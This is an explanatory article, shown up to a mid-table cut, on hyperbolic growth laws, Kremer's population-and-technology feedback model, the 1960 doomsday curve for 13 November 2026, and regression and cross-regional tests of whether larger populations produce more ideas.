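# Increasing returns, the demographic transition and the long-run rate of economic growth

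## Exponential growth, faster growth and the historical record

The long-run rate of economic growth is the pace at which population, output and income rise over centuries and millennia. That pace was extremely slow for most of history, but it increased as the human population grew. A large population grew faster, in percentage terms, than a small one had. Economists usually explain this with a feedback loop in which more people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and the percentage growth rate in the richest countries has since been roughly constant. Economists now use the same models to study what happens when populations shrink, and what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work of people.

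### Growth rates, doubling times and the growth law

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over a year, as a percentage of its level. A village of 1,000 people that gains 10 people in a year grows at 1%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large, which at a steady 1% is about 69 years.

Growth is exponential when the percentage growth rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. In a savings account paying a fixed 1% a year, 1,000 pounds becomes about 2,000 after 69 years and about 4,000 after another 69. An economy that grew by only 0.01% every year would also be growing exponentially, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means fast.

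Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A savings account would grow this way if it paid 1% interest on a balance of 1,000 pounds, 2% on 2,000 and 4% on 4,000.

A single equation covers both cases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

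growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is the level of the quantity (such as people or dollars of output), s is a constant that sets the overall speed, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. With B = 0, the level makes no difference and growth is exponential at rate s. Doubling the level doubles the growth rate if B = 1 and raises it by about 41% if B = 0.5. A negative B describes growth that slows as the quantity gets larger, as biologists see when fruit flies breed in a milk bottle.

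When B is not zero, the solution for the level at time t, starting from y₀, is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

For a positive B, the expression in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Because the expression is raised to a negative power, y goes to infinity as it approaches zero, which is called a finite-time singularity. Since s·y₀^B is today's growth rate, the date simplifies to 1/(B × today's growth rate). For a quantity now growing at 1% a year, that is 100/B years away.

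| Scale exponent B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | never |
| 0.1 | 67 years | 62 years | 58 years | year 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years | year 200 |
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | year 100 |

The doubling times show why any positive B ends this way. Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. With B = 1, the doublings take 50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on, which sum to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. With a smaller B the times shrink more slowly, but each is still a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total is finite. A small B only delays the date, and growth looks almost exponential for a long time. With B = 0.1, the first doubling takes 67 years, compared with 69 under exponential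 growth. A century or two of data could easily be too little to tell the two apart.

Growth can be super-exponential without having a singularity. If the growth rate gained one percentage point with each doubling, instead of being multiplied by a fixed factor, successive doublings would take about 48, 28, 20 and 15 years. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so growth would speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. Roodman points out that a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee has this property. Accelerating growth in the historical record therefore does not by itself establish the power law above, though most of the literature uses it.

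If a fitted curve has a singularity, where population becomes infinite at a finite date, the growth law must stop holding before that date. The arithmetic alone does not determine when it will stop holding or what will follow.

### What could make growth speed up

The usual explanation for why growth would rise with the size of an economy is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. A thousand bakers, for example, can follow the same recipe. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 article that much of the later work builds on, Kremer points out that inventing a technology costs the same however many people use it.

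Nonrival ideas lead to increasing returns, which means that doubling all inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output. A town with one bakery can double its bread by opening a second with the same number of ovens and staff and the same amount of flour, and both can use the same recipe. If a better recipe also doubles the bread made from the same ingredients and labour, the town has four times as much bread as it started with.

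Increasing returns produce accelerating growth only if inputs grow when output does. An input is accumulable if people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. Seed and ploughs are accumulable, because a farmer can keep part of the harvest as seed or sell part of it to buy a plough. Land is not, because reinvesting the harvest doesn't increase the total amount of land in the valley.

Population can be accumulable as well. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs gains in output, and income per person stays near a constant level. Suppose farmers in a valley get a better plough and harvest a fifth more grain. More of their children survive, and after a few generations a fifth more people live there, each eating about as much as their great-grandparents did. Total output in such an economy is therefore roughly proportional to population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human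 Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, uses this relationship to start his series for gross world product (GWP, the total output of the world economy in a year). He multiplies 4 million people in 10,000 BCE by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, and gets $1.6 billion.

After the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, higher income no longer brings faster population growth. For example, a woman might have seven children and bury three, her daughter might have four who all live, and her granddaughter, richer than either, might have two. Death rates commonly fall before birth rates do, and in between the population grows very fast. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, writes that around 1960 medicine, sanitation and better food supply were cutting deaths in many countries while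 births stayed high.

### The record of world population

Kremer assembled world population estimates going back a million years, though the early ones are necessarily rough. The table gives a selection from his series, with doubling times calculated from his growth rates. The last row is the United Nations projection from *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the United Nations still lists as its latest edition, as reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

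| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year* | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | about 15,000 years |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | about 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | about 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | about 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | about 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | about 34 years |
| 2026 | 8,301 | 0.83% | about 83 years |

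*For the rows to 1960, the average rate from that year to the next date in Kremer's series.

Between 10,000 BCE and 1960 the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. This is fairly close to the growth law with B = 1, under which the two multiples would be equal. It is far from exponential growth, under which the growth rate in the third column would be constant.

The rise was uneven. In Kremer's figures, the population did not grow from 200 to 400 or in the thirteenth century, for which he notes the Mongol invasions. It shrank in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck, and did not grow between 1600 and 1650, for which he notes the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty.

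The pattern reverses after 1960. Since then, the population has nearly tripled and its growth rate has more than halved. The growth rate in 2026 is the same as in the early twentieth century, when there were about a fifth as many people.

### The doomsday curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published the best-known fit of the growth law in *Doomsday* (1960), just before this reversal. They began by contrasting people with other animals. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so each extra fly makes life harder for the rest. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. They supposed that the growth rate of such a species might rise with its population.

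To check, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the law by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Their result corresponds to a scale exponent of about 1.01 and a singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The fitted population is 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until the singularity. The root-mean-square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. They added that Napoleon, with the population figures of his day, could have got the date right to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

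The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's title names Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke and that the paper's own margin of error does not support it. Roodman suspects that the three settled on the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it, because fixing the date turns the calculation into an ordinary straight-line fit in logarithms.

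The day has now passed. The next table compares their formula with population figures from Kremer and, in the last two rows, from the United Nations.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| mid-2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the curve predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website, which collects the follow-ups, lists one published in *Science* in 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Demographers had called the original paper ridiculous in letters to the journal, but in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was more accurate than many professional forecasts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed,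 dates the end of its accuracy to about 1993. Similarly, the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994.

The actual growth rate, however, had diverged from the curve's well before that. Population grew at 2.0% a year in the 1960s, against 1.6% on the curve, and at 1.8% in the 1980s, against 2.4%. The lead gained in the 1950s and 1960s kept total population above the curve for years after growth had stopped accelerating, so anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have concluded that the law still held.

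How badly the paper failed depends on what one takes it to have claimed. Cohen objects that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. The equation makes none, but the second half of the paper is about this choice and proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek and doubts that von Foerster ever expected the singularity. The world's birth rate is now just under half its 1960 value, as Berliner Zeitung notes. The curve described the previous two thousand years well, but it had no term for a change in how many children people want, and fitting it to data from before that change could not have supplied one.

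### Three changes with different dates

Growth changed in at least three ways in modern times, up to a century and a half apart. People often treat these changes as one when they say that growth "slowed down" or "became exponential".

Income per person in the leading economies has grown exponentially since about 1820, at a nearly constant rate. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year over that period, enough to double roughly every 41 years. These figures do not directly measure growth in population or in the world's total output.

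The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the peak at just over 2% a year in 1963, while Roodman puts it at 2.1% in 1968. Both agree that the rate has since halved. The population itself is still rising, and UN Geneva (2024) reports a projection that it will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

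The growth rate of world output was the last to stop rising, in about the early 1970s. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, found that estimates of world output from year 1 to 1973 lie very close to a curve that rises with the inverse square of the time left before it reaches infinity, in July 2005. This is the growth law with B = 0.5. Roodman's preferred estimate, from a series that starts in 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of about 3.7% a year, and Roodman finds that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts from earlier history. Korotayev's fit stops at 1973, so it dates the end of the acceleration only loosely.

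World output could keep accelerating for 150 years after American incomes had settled into steady growth because output is population multiplied by income per person. Until the 1960s, population growth was still rising, and more and more countries were leaving subsistence and starting to grow. This catch-up still boosts world output, as Roodman notes of China, but it can last only until the poorer countries have caught up.

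## How population and technology speed each other up

Under the growth law with B = 1, the growth rate of population doubles whenever population does. Kremer derives that law from three assumptions: the amount of land is fixed, population adjusts until income per person returns to a constant level, and each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population.

### The simple model

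The first equation gives the output that people produce on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and p is the number of people. The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less output than the one before. If α is two-thirds, as in most of Kremer's examples, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per person, Y/p = A/p^(1−α), falls by about 21%.

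The second equation is Malthusian. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. This level need not be bare physical subsistence, and it can differ between countries. In the simple model population adjusts instantly, so income per person is always ȳ. Setting A / p^(1−α) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the number of people that a given technology supports:

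p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3 the outer exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. With the old technology, eight times as many people would produce only four times the output from the same land. The new technology doubles that to eight times, so output per person is unchanged. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, or 1/(1−α) times as fast in general.

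The third equation describes research. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use every idea, technology improves in proportion to the number of people:

growth rate of A = g · p

The constant g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of p = g · p / (1−α)

Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.01% a year, and their population grows by 0.03% a year as a result. When the population reaches 200 million, technology improves by 0.02% a year and population grows by 0.06%. All of this acceleration comes from the research equation. If technology improved at the same rate regardless of population size, population would still grow exponentially, but its growth rate would stay constant.

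The p in the research equation covers everyone whose ideas can reach the economy, even after a long delay. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was rich because it had the skills and institutions to use technology from elsewhere. The model therefore doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or grow faster than small ones. To test it across places, Kremer has to compare societies that had no contact with each other.

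Crowding can make people poorer, and poorer people may invent less, so Kremer lets research productivity rise with income. If population then increases for an outside reason, such as a change in how many children people want, each person has less income and fewer ideas. Total invention still rises unless a person's chance of inventing something increases faster than the cube of income. The cube comes from a land share of one-third, which he considers generous, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies also have to make clothing and shelter. If the model includes capital and land's share is a tenth, the threshold is the seventh power of income. Over the long run this effect matters even less, because population in the model mostly grows after technology has improved enough to support more people at the same income per person,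 ȳ.

Population cannot adjust instantly, because there is a limit to how fast it can grow. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond, so income per person rises slowly as technology improves faster, and eventually people have smaller families.

### When ideas get harder to find

The simple research equation assumes that twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. It also assumes that a given number of people can improve technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Neither has to be true. Kremer therefore also uses a more general equation, building on work by the economist Charles Jones:

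Ȧ = g · p^λ · A^φ

Ȧ is the amount that people add to technology in a year. The exponent λ measures how this amount changes when more people do research at the same time. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, twice as many people make only 41% more progress. If they specialise and learn from each other, λ can be greater than 1.

The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. When φ is positive, past discoveries help people make new ones, as better lenses help astronomers. When φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, perhaps because people made the easy ones first. At φ = 0, these effects cancel, and each discovery adds the same absolute amount to technology.

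Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = g · p^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, a constant number of people produce slower and slower percentage growth as technology advances. This is what it means here for ideas to get harder to find. It happens even when φ is between 0 and 1, because past ideas help people find new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

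In a Malthusian economy, though, the number of people isn't constant. Write ℓ for 1−α, which is land's share of output in this model. Technology is then proportional to p^ℓ, and substituting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of p ∝ p^(λ − ℓ(1−φ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The scale exponent B is λ − ℓ(1−φ), and growth is super-exponential if B is positive. When φ is below 1, B is positive exactly when λ/(1−φ) is greater than ℓ. This ratio is called the returns to research, or r. It is the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research input is permanently 1% higher.

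The table shows the effects of one doubling of technology, with λ = 1 and ℓ = 1/3. The third column gives the new growth rate of technology, relative to the old one, if population stays the same. The fourth gives the same ratio after population has risen eightfold, which the better technology makes possible.

| φ | r | Growth rate, same population | Growth rate, eight times the population | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
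| 1 | infinite | unchanged | 8 times | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | one-half | 4 times | 2/3 |
| −1 | 1/2 | one-quarter | 2 times | 1/3 |
| −2 | 1/3 | one-eighth | unchanged | 0 |
| −3 | 1/4 | one-sixteenth | one-half | −1/3 |

With φ = −1, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage progress that a given number of people make to a quarter. But each doubling also comes with an eightfold rise in population, so growth becomes twice as fast. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. At φ = −2, the extra people exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. Below −2, population and technology continue to rise, but at a falling percentage rate.

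Kremer estimates λ and φ by combining a condition from the distant past with one from the present. If population growth was historically proportional to population, then λ − ℓ(1−φ) = 1. For the modern period, he assumes that technology grows steadily at 2% a year while population in the leading economies grows at 1%. Steady growth requires technology to grow r times as fast as population, so r = 2. With ℓ = 1/3, the two conditions give φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. I would not rely much on these exact values, since they depend on two round growth rates and on the assumption that the modern economy is in a steady state.

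In a rival explanation, population has no effect on technology. With λ = 0 and φ = 4, technology would speed up its own growth, and population growth would still be proportional to population. Kremer rejects this because each doubling of technology would then make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up nearly that much. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, and it certainly did not rise above 3.5% in the twentieth. He concedes that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped below 1. But that would mean a discovery now does less to make the next one likely than it once did, which seems odd given how much more systematic science has become.

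### Several inputs that can grow

So far the only inputs besides technology have been land and people. Adding capital makes acceleration easier, because people can build more machines as output rises. Kremer finds that the formula for B keeps the same form, but ℓ is now land's share alone. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, B rises from 2/3 to 0.9 if land's share of output is a tenth.

Roodman generalises this to any number of inputs. In his main example,

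Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

where K is capital, P is population, H is human capital (people's skills and education) and R is natural resources. Resources are fixed, so ℓ = 0.1. Each of the other inputs, including technology, grows when people reinvest some of the output in it, and shrinks through wear, death or forgetting. Technology therefore improves according to

Ȧ = s · A^φ · Y − losses

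where s is the rate of investment in research. Research here uses output in general, which can pay for laboratories and instruments as well as salaries. In a Malthusian economy this makes little difference, since output is proportional to population anyway. It matters a great deal once output and population stop rising together.

We can quickly see what the model implies by assuming that capital, population and human capital all keep pace with output. Their exponents sum to 1−ℓ, so Y is proportional to A · Y^(1−ℓ), and A is therefore proportional to Y^ℓ. Ignoring losses, the growth rate of technology is proportional to Y / A^(1−φ), and substituting for A gives Y^(1−ℓ(1−φ)). This is the same exponent as before with λ = 1.

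Roodman's own derivation doesn't assume that the inputs keep pace. He asks whether an economy could stand still, with reinvestment in each input exactly replacing what is lost, and whether it would return to that state after a small disturbance. In his main example, it would not return if

1/(1−φ) > ℓ

With ℓ = 0.1, this holds for any φ above −9. That is a very weak requirement, since even the rather pessimistic figure he derives from American research data is about −3. His example also lets technology shift parents' spending from having more children towards educating them, but with equal exponents on population and human capital, the two effects cancel.

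An unstable economy can shrink as well as grow. Roodman illustrates this with two simulations that both have φ = −0.5 and start with a population of 1. In the first, the other inputs start at 0.03107, losses exceed reinvestment, and the economy sinks into a poverty trap. In the second, they start at 0.03117, and output barely changes for a very long time before exploding around 1800. The second simulation shows that one set of equations, with no change in its parameters, can produce both a long stagnation and a sudden take-off. It isn't evidence that history worked this way, because Roodman picked the starting value to produce that date.

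### Comparing r with ℓ

In both models, if every input except the fixed ones can grow with output, growth tends to accelerate when r is greater than ℓ, is exponential when the two are equal, and slows down when r is smaller. Roodman's simulations add the condition that the economy must start far enough above the level at which losses outweigh gains.

A 1% increase in population eventually raises technology by r%. It also leaves everyone with slightly less land, which lowers income per person by ℓ%. If r is greater than ℓ, income per person ends up higher, so the population grows again and the next round starts from a larger base. If r is smaller than ℓ, the extra people cannot support themselves at the old income, and the loop dies out.

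Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use the same comparison to ask whether a permanently larger population would be richer per person when population no longer follows income. Their answer depends mainly on whether r is greater than the share of income that goes to natural resources. They put this share at less than 5% of world income, counting energy, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture.

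The rule rests on some strong assumptions. Both models use a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If each input earns what an extra unit of it would add to output, its exponent is also its share of income, and this share stays the same however scarce the input becomes. If machines and labour were poor substitutes for land, land's share would rise as the economy outgrew it, and ℓ could eventually overtake r. Eden and Kuruc find no trend in the resource share over half a century in which the world's population doubled, which is some evidence against this for the recent past. But the share might still rise in an economy a thousand times larger.

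Roodman also assumes fixed investment rates, so people in his model don't save less as they get richer or move money out of research when it stops being profitable. If they did, growth could slow even with r greater than ℓ.

Finally, ℓ depends on which inputs can grow with output, and population does so only while the economy is Malthusian. If population stopped responding to output in Roodman's example, labour would be a fixed input, like natural resources, and ℓ would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. If human capital could not grow either, ℓ would be 0.7. With φ = −3, and so r = 0.25, the economy passes the test when ℓ is 0.1 but fails it when ℓ is 0.4 or 0.7.

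### Why more people might invent more

The models take it for granted that more people produce more technology. Economists have given two quite different reasons for this.

The older argument is that a larger population has more potential inventors. *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size* (Simon, 1980) traces it to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one is more likely to find an ingenious person among 4 million people than among 400. *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (Kuznets, 1960) develops it more fully. If 0.05% of people are geniuses, doubling the population doubles the number of geniuses, provided that the additional people are as well educated and equipped as everyone else.

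Kuznets thought knowledge would probably grow more than in proportion to population, which corresponds to λ above 1. Discoveries in chemistry help physicists, and both help physiologists, so a larger group that covers more fields gets more out of each. He also thought creative people do better work in a dense intellectual atmosphere, which would explain why so much creative work happens in cities. He called the argument venturesome, and noted that it implies a smaller population could not make up the difference with more intensive training.

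The main argument for λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Simon points to fights over patent priority as evidence that different people often have the same idea. If everyone agrees on which problems are the most valuable, extra researchers may crowd into them. Simon replies that each new idea can combine with a vast number of existing ones, so the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of people looking for them. His model has increasing returns to extra people at first, then constant returns once duplication has almost vanished. This result depends on how many of the combinations are worth anything, which nobody knows.

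The demographer Ansley Coale was unconvinced by the idea. In a letter that Simon quotes, he lists small communities with extraordinary achievements, including classical Athens and Renaissance Florence, which had about as many people as Trenton, New Jersey. These examples show that research productivity per person varies enormously, which is compatible with the model because g can differ between places and periods for many reasons. Kremer argues that such differences may well dominate comparisons between countries or over short periods, but that population still matters over the long run as long as the differences are unrelated to it. Florence could also draw on ideas from far outside the city.

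The other explanation comes from the economist Ester Boserup, who argued in 1965 that population pressure forces people to change their methods. Farmers with plenty of land can leave each plot fallow for many years and get their food with relatively little work. As the population grows, they have to farm the same plots more often, which takes more work for each unit of food, so they have no reason to do it before they need to. According to the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, Boserup found that people had known about many techniques long before population growth led them to use them. But population pressure doesn't always have this effect. *Time, scarcity, and abundance* notes that poor farmers may reasonably avoid risky new methods, and that bad transport can leave them with little incentive to grow a surplus.

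Kremer objects to Boserup's explanation because income and the rate of technological change have risen together. If need drives people to invent, they should have put less effort into inventing as they became richer. I think this is a strong objection for the last two centuries, when both rose a great deal. It is weaker for the earlier period, when income per person hardly changed and the two explanations predict much the same. Boserup's examples are also largely about people adopting techniques that already existed, so she could be right about why farmers took up a method and Kuznets right about where it came from.

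The explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at when people innovated. In Lemmen's (2011) numerical model of the transition to agriculture, which is built on Malthusian principles, innovation was still greatest when population pressure was highest. The labels given to models don't help either. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, describes Kremer's model as a synthesis of Malthus and Boserup, but Kremer explicitly rejects Boserup's mechanism, and his model shares with her work only the idea that more people lead to better technology.

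The same ambiguity surrounds Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Lee with the first dynamic model to combine the effect of technology on population with the effect of population on technology. Kremer attributes the effect of population on technology to Boserup, while Roodman attributes it to Kuznets. The equation fits either interpretation, because technology improves faster in it when there are more people, whatever the reason.

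Lee's equations, unlike Kremer's, make growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth in his model can keep speeding up without a singularity. The feedback between population and technology is therefore enough to explain acceleration, while the singularity comes from Kremer's choice of equations.

Lee's model also suggests why the feedback would be hard to observe. If something outside the model makes population grow faster, income per person falls at first, perhaps for several centuries, and later rises above where it would have been. Even over population cycles as long as 500 years, income falls when population rises and rises when it falls, which hides the technological progress that the extra people produce.

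## Tests on world population and on isolated societies

The loop between population and technology has two links, "people cause ideas" and "ideas cause people". Nobody has a good measure of technology that goes back thousands of years, so Kremer tests both links at once by comparing the world's population with its growth rate.

### The regression on world population

Kremer divides the time since one million BCE into 37 periods. For each he takes the population at the start and the average growth rate until the next date, and then fits a straight line through the 37 points. The simple model predicts a line that slopes upwards and passes through zero. If technology improved at a steady rate of its own, the line should be flat. He gets

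growth rate (% a year) = 0.524 × population (billions) − 0.002

The slope has a standard error of 0.026, so it is about 20 standard errors from zero, and the intercept is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The R² is 0.92, so the line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The R² is this high largely because of the twentieth century, when both population and growth were far higher than before. An average over thousands of years is also less noisy than an average over ten, so he tries giving the long periods more weight. The slope barely changes, but the R² falls to 0.62.

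| Data | Periods | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all periods | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| World, long periods weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| World, from 200 BCE | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| World, evenly spaced periods from 200 BCE | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |
| World, Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| World, Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.82 |
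| World, Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 0.98 |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| China | 22 | 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| India | 22 | 4.08 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The slope for evenly spaced periods is about twice as steep because most of these periods last 200 years. Growth speeds up over that time, so a period's average growth rate is high relative to its starting population.

The regional results are weaker evidence than they seem, because ideas could spread between regions. All three regions' populations rose along with the world's, so each region would show an upward slope even if the size of its own population made no difference.

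Kremer also estimates the scale exponent B instead of assuming that it is 1. When he gives longer periods more weight, he gets 1.03 on the full sample and 1.22 on a sample that stops at 1960 to leave out the recent slowdown. Without the weights, he gets 1.43 and 0.91. He advises treating these estimates with caution because quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well, but the estimates do rule out exponential growth.

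Random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the relation, since an estimate that is too low for one date makes growth after that date look too high. Systematic errors are a bigger worry, and the oldest figures are partly guesswork. The regression also cannot show that population was the cause. The calendar year explains almost nothing when he adds it to the regression, but a variable that grows exponentially with the year can, at some growth rates, replace population as the explanatory variable. He replies that few economic variables grew exponentially over this period.

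### Where the relation weakens

The relation is not consistently significant within the historical period. Kremer reruns the unweighted regression on longer and longer samples, each starting a million years ago, to see when population becomes statistically significant. It is significant by 4000 BCE and remains so until the second century CE, as the Roman empire starts to decline. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, but not in the next three periods, which include the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. After 1500, it is insignificant only from 1600 to 1650.

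With the weights, population is significant at every date after 4000 BCE. But the weights give more influence to the very long periods before farming, when both population and growth were close to zero. Much of this result therefore comes from the contrast between hunter-gatherers and farmers. Between 1000 and 200 BCE, the world had 50 to 150 million people, and its population grew at about 0.14% a year. Over the next thousand years, it had 150 to 220 million people, and its population never grew faster than 0.06% a year.

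In a draft marked as very preliminary, Birchenall finds no strong relation between population and growth in data that end in 1400. When he fits the growth law to the figures up to 200 BCE, the projected population reaches its modern size around the year 1000. When he fits it to the figures up to 1500, the acceleration disappears, and the projection for the year 2000 is below 1 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 6 billion. He also gets a very good fit from three constant growth rates: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since.

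Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds more support for the growth law, but only by fitting three separate curves. Each has B = 1. In the units of the regression above, the slope is about 2.2 from 10,000 to 500 BCE, 0.34 from 500 to 1200 CE and 0.45 from 1400 to 1950. Nielsen takes the curves as evidence against the view that population stagnated and then took off. However, the simple model doesn't explain the first change of slope, which would mean that an extra person in the Middle Ages contributed less than a sixth as much to growth as an extra person in the Neolithic. The curves also don't test whether a larger population produces more ideas, because Nielsen fits population against time without looking at technology.

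Average population growth still rose over the long run before industrialisation. Kremer puts it at less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Growth was therefore faster in eras with more people, though three averages are too few to tell a smooth acceleration from a couple of jumps.

### The fitted line at today's population

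Kremer's data end in 1990. The table below applies his fitted line to later and earlier dates, using the United Nations projection for 2026.

| From | Population (billions) | Growth on the fitted line | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1300 | 0.36 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
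| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33% | 1.81% |
| 2026 | 8.30 | 4.35% | 0.83% |

At 4.35% a year, the world's population would grow by about 360 million people in 2026 and double in 16 years. It will actually grow by about 70 million. This gap is far larger than any earlier one, and it comes from smaller families, whereas the fourteenth-century shortfall came from wars and epidemics.

In Kremer's 1993 study, a standard test for a change in the relation at 1970 found little evidence of one in the weighted regression but did find evidence in the unweighted one. Using data up to 2024, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the departure from the old trend to about 1966.

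### Technology and population density before 1500

The regression is evidence that larger populations produce more ideas only if new ideas also increase population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, point out that Kremer assumes this second link, and they test it separately. If it holds, places with better technology in 1500 should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes per person.

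They measure technology by the number of years since people in each present-day country took up farming, which population in 1500 could not have influenced. An early start gave a society longer to develop writing, cities and specialised crafts. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming is associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500, after allowing for land productivity, latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

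Something else could have caused both early farming and dense settlement. Ashraf and Galor therefore repeat the exercise using only the differences in when farming began that they can predict from the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication native to each region. In the 96 countries with such data, the effect is larger, at about 2.1%. They find similar patterns for the years 1 and 1000, and when they replace the date of farming with a direct index of technology.

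The effects on income per person are statistically indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth as large as those on population density. This is good evidence that ideas increase population. The evidence on income is weaker because too few countries have income estimates for these dates to repeat the wild-species test.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

An ideal test of whether people cause ideas would compare societies that started with the same technology but different numbers of people, and that stayed apart for thousands of years. The end of the last ice age created roughly these conditions. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all five regions began with similar technology and the same population density, so the larger regions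 began with more people. If people cause ideas, the larger regions should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in about 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
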